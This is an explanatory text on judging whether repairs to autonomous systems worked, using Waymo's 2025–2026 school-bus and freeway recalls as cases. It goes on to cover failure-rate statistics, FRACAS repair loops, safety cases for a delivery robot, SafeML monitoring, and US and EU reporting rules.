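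Waymo did not name an incident when it paused freeway rides in May, but a passenger, Elliot Slade, had already published an account of one. He wrote that the car "sped up to highway speeds through construction trucks" and that the police gave chase (quoted in SFist, 2026).

Waymo's June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise roadworks better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in them. Waymo also changed how it tracked planned closures and made remote workers better able to help a car that had entered one. It began to resume freeway service on 25 June, four days before the last car received the update.

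The repair may have looked successful for the next three months. The published accounts of the recalls list no entries between 25 June and the end of September. If there were none, an observer in late September would have seen 14 weeks without one, but eight entries then followed in just over five weeks.

On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). On 6 November another tried to overtake police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, briefly using the shoulder. Waymo narrowed the operating domain that day to keep its cars away from closed lanes. On 9 November three more cars drove into roadworks marked with cones, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, which draws on Waymo's filing.

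That last failure is the most informative of the series. Restricting where a device may go is normally more dependable than correcting its judgement, because the device doesn't have to recognise the danger. But a restriction on closed lanes depends on knowing which lanes are closed, and a list of planned closures goes out of date if a road crew starts early or moves its cones. The restriction that followed covered all freeways, which avoids this problem.

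On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the latest entries had happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective action. Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets. On 19 November it filed a second recall, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 autumn entries. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that the company was still working on a final remedy at the end of the month.

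#### A repair with only one known failure behind it

Waymo filed another recall on the same day, for a much rarer problem. In May 2026 a car correctly stopped for a police officer directing traffic by hand, but passing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. When the road ahead looked clear, the car moved off without permission and hit a vehicle that had been out of view. The software had recognised the order to stop but did not keep to it once the officer was hidden.

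Waymo finished updating its fleet on 6 November. It knew of only one collision with this cause, so for a long time the absence of a second will be only weak evidence that the update worked. Staged trials in which somebody repeatedly steps behind a van would give better evidence, since the trigger is known and easy to recreate.

### What counts as the same failure

A recurrence, as defined earlier, is a later failure that fits the same description, whatever its cause. So whether the school-bus failure recurred depends on who writes its description.

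Waymo's recall report describes a car that stops, or begins to stop, and then moves off because it has calculated that it is blocking a priority vehicle. The incident on 12 January does not fit this description, because the car moved off on a remote worker's advice. NHTSA's letter of December 2025 uses a much wider description, which includes passing a school bus at any time while its stop arm is out. Under that description, the same incident is clearly a recurrence. Waymo could therefore have completely fixed the fault it described, and NHTSA would still be right that the violations continued.

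The wording of the recall report suggests that other causes may have existed all along. The engineers found the fault while analysing "increased rates" of cars passing buses with the stop arm extended. If the rate before the increase was above zero, perfectly correcting the August change would only have returned violations to their summer level. Waymo has not published the earlier rate.

The description in the freeway recalls changed from construction zones in June to closed lanes in November, a term that also covers lanes police have blocked with their vehicles. Better recognition of cones and roadworks would not stop a car from trying to pass a police roadblock, so at least some of the autumn incidents may have involved faults that the June update did not address. This explanation is less convincing for the incidents on 9 November in which cars drove among cones, because they closely resemble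 those of 18 May.

Ordinary cars raise the same question. On 13 November 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into Honda engines that fail to restart after switching themselves off at a stop, following 701 complaints. An earlier investigation into similar failures already covered all of these vehicles except the 2026 models, but the agency noted that the failures in the new one appeared to have different root causes and responded differently to repairs.

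Engineers need the narrow description of the fault to judge a repair. If they count every bus that a car passes as evidence against the November update, they may discard a good correction and leave the remote worker's screen unchanged. A school district has more use for the wide description, because a child crossing the road is in the same danger whichever component failed. When a company announces that it has fixed a narrowly described fault, parents can misunderstand this to mean that the cars now stop for buses.

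Sorting the later incidents by cause requires knowing what software each car was running and whether a remote worker was involved. NHTSA asked Waymo for both, along with video starting at least 30 seconds before each violation. The software version matters especially for incidents during the rollout, because a car that passed a bus on 10 November 2025, for example, might have had either version.

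It is also hard to tell from the records which part of a remedy worked. The November 2025 release contained other improvements to the cars' behaviour around school buses, and the June 2026 remedy combined new software with new procedures. If violations fall after such a release, the company may not know which change to keep when it next rewrites the software.

### Counts without exposure

Most of the known incidents came after the remedy, but this does not prove that the remedy failed, because the period after it was much longer. Waymo finished the update eight weeks after the first known event, and NHTSA opened its query 50 weeks after that.

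Suppose there were 20 incidents before the remedy and 30 after it. The weekly rate would still have fallen, from 2.5 to 0.6. The second rate would be somewhat higher if calculated per school week, because that excludes the holidays, and growth in the fleet would make it lower if calculated per encounter.

The timing of incidents within the second period could reverse this conclusion. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that Waymo, in reply to the query, said it had "received no citations since March 2026". If all 30 later incidents happened by the end of March, they fell within about 19 weeks, including several holiday weeks, and the rate per school week was not far below the old one. In that case the November update achieved little, and something else must explain the improvement in spring. NHTSA's notice gives neither the total nor the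 dates, so an outsider can't tell which account is right.

The missing figure is the number of times a Waymo car encountered a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for it, vehicle by vehicle, in December 2025. Waymo has said publicly that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. If the number were 3,000 a week, 25 school weeks without a violation would include 75,000 encounters, enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate was below one in 25,000. That would be a strong result, provided that "encounter" means a bus stopped with its lights flashing, rather than any bus the car drove near, and that no violation went unnoticed.

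Freeway entries raise a similar problem. There were 13 over 38 days in spring and 11 over 40 days in autumn, but the cars may have passed many more closures in autumn, because freeway driving was restricted for part of the spring period and Waymo expanded its service in the Bay Area, Sacramento and San Diego in August. The number of closures they met would be a better measure of exposure than miles, since miles of open freeway don't test how the cars handle closures.

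The entries also came in clusters. All 13 in spring fell on three dates, with five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same badly marked closure, so seven entries in a day may provide little more information than one. Each car was a separate danger to road workers, but for estimating a rate, the spring record is closer to three failures than to 13.

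Totals can also make a company's record look worse than it is. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found from federal data that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more of them on the road, while the crash rate per million miles fell.

### Who was watching

Somebody has to notice a failure before it can enter the record. The number of reported failures is roughly

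encounters × chance of failure × chance that somebody notices and reports it.

A change in the share of violations that people report can hide a change in the failure rate. Suppose Waymo's cars meet 10,000 stopped buses a month and illegally pass one in 1,000 of them, and that people report a fifth of these violations. The public record shows two a month. A repair then halves the failure rate, but publicity has made drivers and parents more alert, and they now report three-fifths of the violations. The public record rises to three a month, so the repair appears to have made things worse.

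Austin's buses carry cameras that photograph vehicles passing an extended stop arm, which is probably one reason so many of the known cases come from there. A city without such cameras could have the same failure rate and no recorded cases, so the figures don't show that the cars behave worse in Austin.

Citations are a still narrower measure, because someone has to notice the violation, identify the car and decide to issue a fine. The first known event in September 2025 led to no citation, although Waymo's own monitoring caught it. "No citations since March" is therefore compatible with some violations in that period. It is good evidence of improvement if the Austin cameras were running and the district kept sending in their recordings, because then the chance of detection stayed about the same.

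The freeway record depends even more on whether someone happened to see what the car did. A passenger with a phone made one of the May entries public. If an empty car drove through a gap in the cones at three in the morning, only Waymo might know.

Waymo can find violations much more reliably than the public can, because its cars record their surroundings all the time. It could search the recordings for every stopped school bus and every closed lane, and have people check a random sample of recordings for violations that the software missed. The human check matters because an automatic search will miss the same things as the cars if both use the same recognition software. For example, a car that didn't recognise a closed lane would not log that it had entered one.

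### Remedies that depend on the driver

Recall queries also cover vehicles with human drivers. On 23 October 2026 NHTSA opened one into Ford pickup trucks whose rear-view cameras reportedly froze even after a software update meant to prevent this. The closest comparison with Waymo is Tesla, which in December 2023 recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen how Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, checks that the driver is paying attention. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a query into that remedy because cars had crashed after receiving the update.

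A later failure can show different things in the two cases. Autopilot requires a person to supervise it. Owners had to switch on part of Tesla's remedy, and drivers could easily reverse some of it. A crash after the update might mean that the new warnings don't work, that the owner never turned them on, or that the driver ignored them. Tesla's remedy has to be judged on how people use it, so the last two explanations don't excuse it, but they would require different repairs.

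Waymo knows which software each car was running and could work out how far it had driven and what it had met on the way. If Waymo published these records, they could be used to answer NHTSA's question more exactly than Tesla's could.

### An apparent improvement that clustering explains

California has long required companies to report the miles their test cars drive and their *disengagements*, occasions when a car leaves automated mode, often because the person at the wheel takes over. Researchers can therefore calculate disengagements per mile. Pan and colleagues used these records to test whether four companies improved between December 2017 and November 2019.

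Their model assumes that the expected number of disengagements for a company in month *t* is

miles driven × e^(α + β*t*).

The number α sets the starting rate, and β describes how the rate per mile changes each month. If β is below zero, the company is improving.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated monthly change in the rate | β, with standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −0.021 ± 0.016 |
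| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −0.072 ± 0.012 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −0.146 ± 0.042 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | +0.008 ± 0.023 |

Waymo drove by far the most miles, so it had the most disengagements even though its rate per mile was the lowest. Ranking the companies by number of disengagements would have put it last instead of first.

The standard errors in the table allow for clustering. Waymo's monthly counts had about twice the variance expected of independent events. Pan and colleagues used the *quasi-Poisson* correction, which multiplies the standard error by the square root of that ratio, here √2.03, or about 1.42. This raised Waymo's standard error from 0.011 to 0.016.

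Before the correction, Waymo's rate seemed to be falling slightly. After it, the 95 per cent range for β runs from about −0.052 to +0.010, a fall of 5 per cent a month to a rise of 1 per cent, so the apparent improvement cannot be distinguished from no change. Cruise's and Pony AI's rates still clearly fell.

Waymo may still have improved. The data are compatible with a fall of 2.1 per cent a month, which would add up to a worthwhile reduction of about 40 per cent over two years. Pan and colleagues recommend that a company in this position keep monitoring and not report progress. They also point out that the correction enlarges the uncertainty without explaining what causes it. The cars may have moved to harder routes in some months, or new cars may have joined the fleet.

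Disengagements are also a poor substitute for failures. A nervous test driver takes over more often than a relaxed one, and a car that does something dangerous without anyone intervening adds nothing to the count. The figures are also old and come from cars under test. California still collects disengagement data, and companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). But a driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to take over, so its failures need a different measure.

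### A low crash rate and a repeated failure

Waymo answers criticism of these incidents mainly with its overall record, saying that its cars are involved in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that the company described the two November recalls as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". Before filing the school-bus recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses.

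The comparison with people has some merit. On East Oltorf Street, five human drivers passed the same bus as the Waymo car, four of them before the car moved. A city that replaced its worst drivers with Waymo cars might well have fewer violations.

A fleet can have a low crash rate and still have a serious specific fault. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes over the distance that a fleet has driven, and the fleet has had five, which is 95 per cent fewer. If its cars also passed 50 stopped school buses without hitting anyone, that figure would stay the same, because none of the 50 incidents was a crash. If one of them had killed a child, the figure would be 94 per cent. The overall rate barely reflects a rare failure that has, by luck, not yet caused a crash, so it can't be used to argue that the failure has gone.

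Likewise, we can infer almost nothing about how often Waymo's cars crash from twenty school-bus violations in Austin, because crash rates depend mostly on ordinary junctions and lane changes. A critic would therefore be wrong to conclude from those violations that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers.

An average over all crashes also gives most weight to collisions between vehicles, while these two failures mainly endanger children and road workers. Philip Koopman, the engineer who analysed the Cruise crash, has long argued that an acceptably safe driverless car must do more than beat human drivers on average. He says it must also avoid driving that would count as negligent in a person, and must not shift risk onto vulnerable groups.

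There is a practical reason to treat a repeated failure more severely in a fleet than in a person. The five drivers in Austin made separate decisions, but Waymo's cars run the same software, so a fault in one is normally present in thousands, and any of them may encounter the conditions that trigger it. Shared software should also make a correct repair far more effective than a fine, because the repair reaches every car within days. If violations continue after a repair, either it did not work or there is another cause that it did not address.

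California's regulator responded to the specific failure by taking Waymo's cars off the freeways, although nobody had been hurt there, and let them keep operating on city streets. To return to the freeways, the company must show that its cars can detect and respond to roadworks and emergency vehicles.

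## Building an argument that a failure will not recur

To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to persuade a regulator that its cars will stop driving into roadworks. Other operators face a similar task after a failure, even if they only have to convince their own managers. Reliability engineers have a standard routine for finding and repairing failures. They present the resulting evidence in a *safety case*, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

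### The repair loop, step by step

Engineers call this routine a *failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system*, or FRACAS, and Pan and colleagues recommend it for AI systems. Suppose a company runs 100 delivery robots that together meet 10,000 red lights a day, and some of the robots have crossed on red. The routine might go as follows.

1. The engineers define the failure as "any part of the robot enters the road while its signal is red", whatever the cause. They record the suspected fault, glare on the lens, separately.
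2. They count exposure. The logs show 40,000 red lights, and a check of the video finds four crossings on red, including one that nobody had reported.
3. They try to reproduce the failure in simulation. If they can't, they calculate the highest failure rate that fits the record and look for a repair that does not depend on the cause.
4. They make the repair.
5. They test around the incident, first with the recorded scene and then with the sun, the bus and the lamp in slightly different positions. They also repeat all their older tests, in case the repair has broken something else.
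6. They install the repair on a few robots, then on the rest, and keep counting red lights and failures.
7. They compare the failure rates before and after.

The last step has to allow for chance in both periods. Suppose there were *x* failures in *n*₁ encounters before the repair, and none in the *n*₂ encounters since. If the repair did nothing and the failures are independent, the chance that all of them would fall in the earlier period is

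(*n*₁ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂))ˣ.

With four failures in 40,000 encounters, this chance drops below 5 per cent after about 45,000 clean encounters, which takes the fleet four and a half days. With only one failure in 40,000, it takes 760,000 clean encounters, or 76 days. The rule of three gives 120,000 for the single failure, but it treats the old failure rate as known. If the failure happens only in low sun, neither the 45,000 nor the 760,000 means much until the fleet has worked through a season of low sun.

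### When the repair is retraining or a tighter permission

Pan and colleagues argue that the loop still works for AI systems if engineers reinterpret some of its terms. A repair can be retraining or a tighter limit on what an agent is allowed to do. Engineers can measure exposure in task-hours or in *tool calls*, which are an agent's uses of other programs. Each failure record should also include the versions of the model, its data and its tools, because otherwise nobody can tell which failures came before the repair.

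After retraining, the engineers need to test the network on more than the original crossing, including on scenes they kept out of the training data. If they simulate 500 variations of the crossing and train on all of them, good results on those variations may show only that the network has learned them. They could instead train on 300 and test on the other 200.

Restricting what a system may do unattended can reduce failures without making the system more reliable. Suppose an agent issues 5,000 refunds a month unattended and gets ten wrong. The company then requires human approval for most refunds, leaving 1,000 unattended, of which the agent gets two wrong. Unattended failures have fallen by 80 per cent, but the rate is still one in 500. The company can truthfully say that customers will see fewer wrong refunds, as long as reviewers catch the agent's other mistakes, but not that it has fixed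 the agent. If it later relaxes the restriction, the failures will probably return.

### Four kinds of repair

The choice of repair determines what the company can claim afterwards.

| Repair | Example for the delivery robot | Claim it supports | Does it work if the cause is unknown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the fault | Retrain the vision software on images with glare | This fault will not cause the failure again | No |
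| Make the effect harmless | Build the robot light, soft and slow | If the failure happens again, it will do little damage | Yes, for effects that somebody foresaw |
| Keep the system out of the triggering conditions | Keep it off the road when the sun is low | The known trigger will not arise in service | Only if the restriction is broad enough to cover the unknown trigger |
| Add an independent check | Lock the wheels unless the traffic light sends a green signal | A wrong decision will not lead to a wrong action unless the check also fails | Yes, unless the same cause defeats the check |

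Removing the fault is the most satisfying repair, but it supports the narrowest claim, because the same failure can have another cause. After Waymo's correction, its cars still passed stopped school buses, at least once for a different reason. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's assurance that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people stayed fully functional while the cars drove past buses. This amounts to claiming that the violations were harmless, which needs its own evidence, such as staged trials with dummies stepping out from behind a bus. The lack of injuries in a few dozen violations is weak support.

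Making the effect harmless is often easier for software agents than for robots. A company can keep backups, or delay an agent's transactions so that somebody can cancel them. But nobody can recall a leaked file or undo a collision. The expected damage is also hard to estimate because, as Pan and colleagues note, most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. If 999 errors cost $10 each and one costs $1 million, the average is about $1,010. Someone who examined 100 of those errors at random would have a 90 per cent chance of missing the $1 million error and estimating the average at $10.

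A restriction on where or when a device operates fails if the device or its operator can't tell when the forbidden conditions are present, as happened when Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes they were supposed to avoid. A ban on the robot crossing roads in low sun requires a reliable way to detect low sun. A ban on crossing roads at all is easier to enforce and would work whatever caused the failure, but the robot could then make far fewer deliveries.

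A check can fail because it isn't independent of the system it checks. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so a second copy of a model is a poor check on the first. The guard that held robot arms still when there was no task also relied on the model it was guarding. For software agents, Pan and colleagues want every consequential action to go through a separate program that the agent cannot alter or switch off. They would describe an agent's duties as carefully as a junior operator's but give the agent no more authority than an untrusted account.

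When the cause is unknown, as it was for the false readings on Qantas Flight 72, the best option is usually to make the failure's effect harmless or to add an independent check. Engineers can also test an independent check without waiting for the original failure to recur, for example by ordering the robot to cross on red a few hundred times and seeing whether the lock stops it.

### A safety case for the delivery robot

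The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends that a claim state exactly which property the system will have, how dependably, and under what assumptions about its surroundings. Different properties can need very different levels of dependability. In one of the Council's examples, a railway signal might be allowed to show a false "stop" once in 10,000 hours but a false "go" only once in 100 million hours. Similarly, a wheel lock that sometimes holds a robot at a green light is a nuisance, but one that releases it at a red light is dangerous.

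*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure of a safety case as claims, arguments and evidence. An argument is the reasoning that connects evidence to a claim. Suppose the company chooses the wheel lock and makes this claim: "In the mapped district, with vision software version 8 and lock version 2, our robots will cross on red no more than once in a million encounters with a red light."

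| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The vision software wrongly decides to cross at no more than one red light in 20,000 | 60,000 red lights without a wrong decision, including decisions that the lock would have blocked |
| When the software decides wrongly, the lock fails no more than one time in 100 | 300 trials in which engineers ordered a robot to cross on red and it never moved |
| The lock does not fail for the same reasons as the vision software | It has its own processor and power supply and uses a radio signal instead of a camera |
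| The lock responds only to the signal for its own crossing | A survey of every crossing in the district |
| Every robot in service has a working lock | A self-test each morning, without which the robot cannot start |

The argument multiplies the first two limits:

1/20,000 × 1/100 = 1/2,000,000.

This leaves a twofold margin. Each limit comes from the rule of three at 95 per cent confidence, so both hold together with at least 90 per cent confidence. Supporting the same claim at 95 per cent confidence from failure-free operation alone would take three million red lights, or 300 days, compared with six days of operation and 300 trials for the safety case.

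Nearly all of that saving depends on the argument's weakest assumption, that the lock and the vision software fail independently. At a complicated junction, the lock might pick up the green signal for a neighbouring crossing, and the software might read the wrong lamp for the same reason. If half of the software's wrong decisions happened at such junctions and the lock failed at all of them, the robots could cross on red once in 40,000 encounters, 25 times as often as claimed. A careful survey might reveal this problem, but another thousand trials at a simple crossing would not.

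Software can do exactly what its designers specified and still fail because they relied on a false assumption. The National Research Council discusses a 1993 accident in Warsaw involving an Airbus A320. The aircraft's software allowed reverse thrust only when both the left and right landing gear were compressed, because its designers assumed they always would be on the ground. The aircraft landed in heavy winds, skimmed over water on the runway for nine seconds before reverse thrust became available, and ran off the end.

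### When the evidence expires

The National Research Council wants engineers to treat software as a new system after any change, because a local change can affect parts that nobody touched. They must re-examine the safety case, though ideally they can reuse most of it. Different changes to the delivery robot would invalidate different parts of its safety case.

| Change | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|
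| A new vision model | The 60,000 red lights |
| A heavier load or a higher speed | The 300 trials of the lock |
| New lock software | The 300 trials and the analysis of shared causes |
| New or temporary traffic lights | The survey of crossings |
| A move to another district | The 60,000 red lights and the survey |

The lock is useful here because the evidence for it can remain valid when the company replaces the vision model. The company still has to collect the 60,000 encounters again, but it could run the new model in the background for six days and log what that model would have done while the old one controls the robots.

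A company that rents its model from a supplier may not know when the model changes. Lee and colleagues point out that suppliers can update models without the system owner's control, so the owner can't freeze the version it tested. It can ask the supplier for a fixed version, or run the same test cases every day and investigate if the answers shift. Some systems may also change themselves. Pan and colleagues would treat every change that such a system keeps as a repair, with its own version number, independent tests and a before-and-after comparison. They would also require a person to confirm the consequential changes.

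Evidence can also become invalid when nobody has changed the system. The National Research Council gives the example of a protection system that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 demands, on the assumption that it faces at most ten demands a year. That amounts to one failure a century. If it turns out to face 100 demands a year, it could fail once a decade, and the operator should take it out of service or add other protection until somebody has reassessed it.

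The robot's lock can provide a similar warning. If its log shows that the vision software would have sent the robot across at one red light in 5,000 instead of one in 20,000, the calculated limit rises to one failure in 500,000. That limit no longer supports the claim, even though no robot has entered the road.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A new advertising screen or a different kind of street lamp can put a robot outside the conditions in which its makers tested it. The SafeML method detects such changes while a system is running. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) uses it to monitor a network that reads traffic signs.

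The network first classifies the image as a type of sign. SafeML then compares the image with the training images for that type, separately for red, green and blue. It uses the *Wasserstein distance*, roughly the average amount by which one set of pixel values would have to shift to match the other. For example, changing 10, 20 and 30 to 40, 50 and 90 takes shifts of 30, 30 and 60, so the distance is 40. SafeML also measures this distance for many random samples. It marks the image as unfamiliar if, in any of the three colours, at most one in 100 samples is as far from the training images as the new image is.

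Arshadizadeh and colleagues fed this result into a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of linked probabilities that also accounted for a vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensors. They tested it on a simulated line of vehicles following a leader. In a typical case where the speed and distance looked safe, an unfamiliar image raised the probability of unreliable perception from 4 to 54 per cent. The vehicle would then switch to a simpler form of cruise control.

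In the ten listed cases with SafeML running, it flagged all six signs that the network misread and two of the four that the network read correctly. The paper also reports occasional misses, without giving a rate. Ten cases chosen largely from the network's mistakes cannot show how SafeML would perform on an ordinary day, and the whole test took place in simulation.

False alarms could be a serious problem on the street. With a threshold of one in 100 for each colour, a calibrated test would flag between 1 and 3 per cent of familiar images. At ten images a second, that is a false alarm every three to ten seconds. A single photograph normally covers a narrower range of colours than thousands of training photographs combined, which may explain some of the false alarms in the experiment.

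The monitor could also miss the failure that matters. If glare washes out only the small red lamp, the image's overall colours may look normal. SafeML would not detect a hung braking program either, because the fault is not in the image. It also helps only if the device can do something safe when the alarm sounds. A robot at the kerb can wait, but one halfway across the road has to keep moving. In a safety case, SafeML could support a claim that the robot usually recognises strange conditions, but on present evidence it could not replace the wheel lock.

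### Where the experts disagree

Pan and colleagues believe established reliability methods can be applied to AI with the changes described above. In Robohub, Winfield argued that learning makes earlier certification invalid, but considered the problem "hard but not intractable". He suggested avoiding neural networks where their opacity was the obstacle, and developing autonomous systems more slowly and under regulation. The National Research Council held that testing alone is very rarely enough to establish high dependability. It also saw no scientific basis for promising that a system will fail less than once in a billion hours on the grounds that its developer followed a demanding process.

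These positions are largely compatible. Pan and colleagues agree that evidence stops being valid after a change, and none of them thinks a clean test run is enough. The positions conflict over how much can be inferred about a new version from an old version's record. Reliability growth models treat successive versions as one improving product, so past failures help to predict future ones. The National Research Council thought that evidence about one software system rarely applies to another, and required a specific reason for reusing it.

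The disagreement matters most to small operators that update often. With a new model every two weeks, the fleet of 100 robots would meet 140,000 red lights per version, enough to support a claim of at most about one failure in 47,000. A fleet of 3,000 would meet 4.2 million, enough for one in 1.4 million. The larger company can therefore support a claim of one in a million using evidence from the current version alone. The smaller one has to use evidence from earlier versions, update less often or rely on a part that does not change, such as the lock. Relying on the lock is the soundest option, because the company most needs the old record after retraining, when that record is least trustworthy.

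Sources also disagree about whether a neural network should be responsible for a critical property at all. The National Research Council wanted one or a few small components to guarantee each such property, because compelling evidence can be produced at a reasonable cost only for small components. That works when a traffic light can send a radio signal, but no small, simple component can recognise a child stepping out from behind a bus, so a driverless car has to depend partly on a learned one. Lee and colleagues accept statistical evidence and comparisons with existing systems in such cases, but acknowledge that these weaken the deductive basis of a traditional safety case. A company that relies on such evidence should therefore make a more modest claim.

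### What the law requires in late 2026

In the United States, a company that recalls a vehicle reports the defect and its remedy to NHTSA. If failures continue, the agency can open a recall query. The query it opened into Waymo's school-bus remedy in November covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters. Much of the scrutiny therefore comes after the remedy is on the road, and the regulator does some of the watching and comparing that is part of FRACAS.

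California's DMV imposed the freeway ban by modifying Waymo's deployment permit (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The DMV will review Waymo's corrections before deciding whether to lift the ban. CBS News reports that Waymo is continuing freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.

A useful safety case would need a maximum failure rate and a number of closures that the cars must pass, but the DMV's reported conditions include neither. To claim that its cars enter no more than one in 10,000 closures, for example, Waymo would need about 30,000 closures without a failure, or fewer if it also had a well-tested independent check. It would also have to count as a failure each time a specialist took over just before a car entered a closed lane, since a driverless car would have had nobody to take over.

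California has also widened its oversight. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists stricter safety criteria for permits, standards for remote workers and broader data reporting. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. According to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*, repeated or severe violations can lead to penalties up to the loss of a permit. The notices should also give the DMV a count of failures that doesn't depend on company reports, though it will include only failures that an officer sees.

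#### Logs and serious incidents in the European Union

The main duties in the EU's AI Act concern systems that it classifies as high-risk. These systems must record events automatically, and the companies that supply and use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices.

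Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The supplier must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later search for the cause. This rule is valuable when failures are hard to reproduce, because a company that immediately installs a new model may destroy the only version that contains the fault.

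The July regulation left Article 73's starting date at 2 August 2026. But the article's reporting duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them start later. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, therefore gives the December 2027 and August 2028 dates for incident reporting too. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives August 2026 because the Commission published it before the postponement.

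A delivery robot would probably count as machinery, which the July regulation moved out of the Act's main regime. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules, including on logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. The requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and will cover high-risk AI that is a safety component of a machine or is itself a machine.

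Under the main regime of the European Union's Act, a company that put at least one unit of a high-risk model on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design stays the same. If the design changes significantly, the Act applies in full. This rule fits the engineering principle that a changed system needs new evidence, but it could discourage good repairs. A manufacturer might choose a small patch over a redesign that would do more to prevent the failure, because the redesign would require a full assessment.
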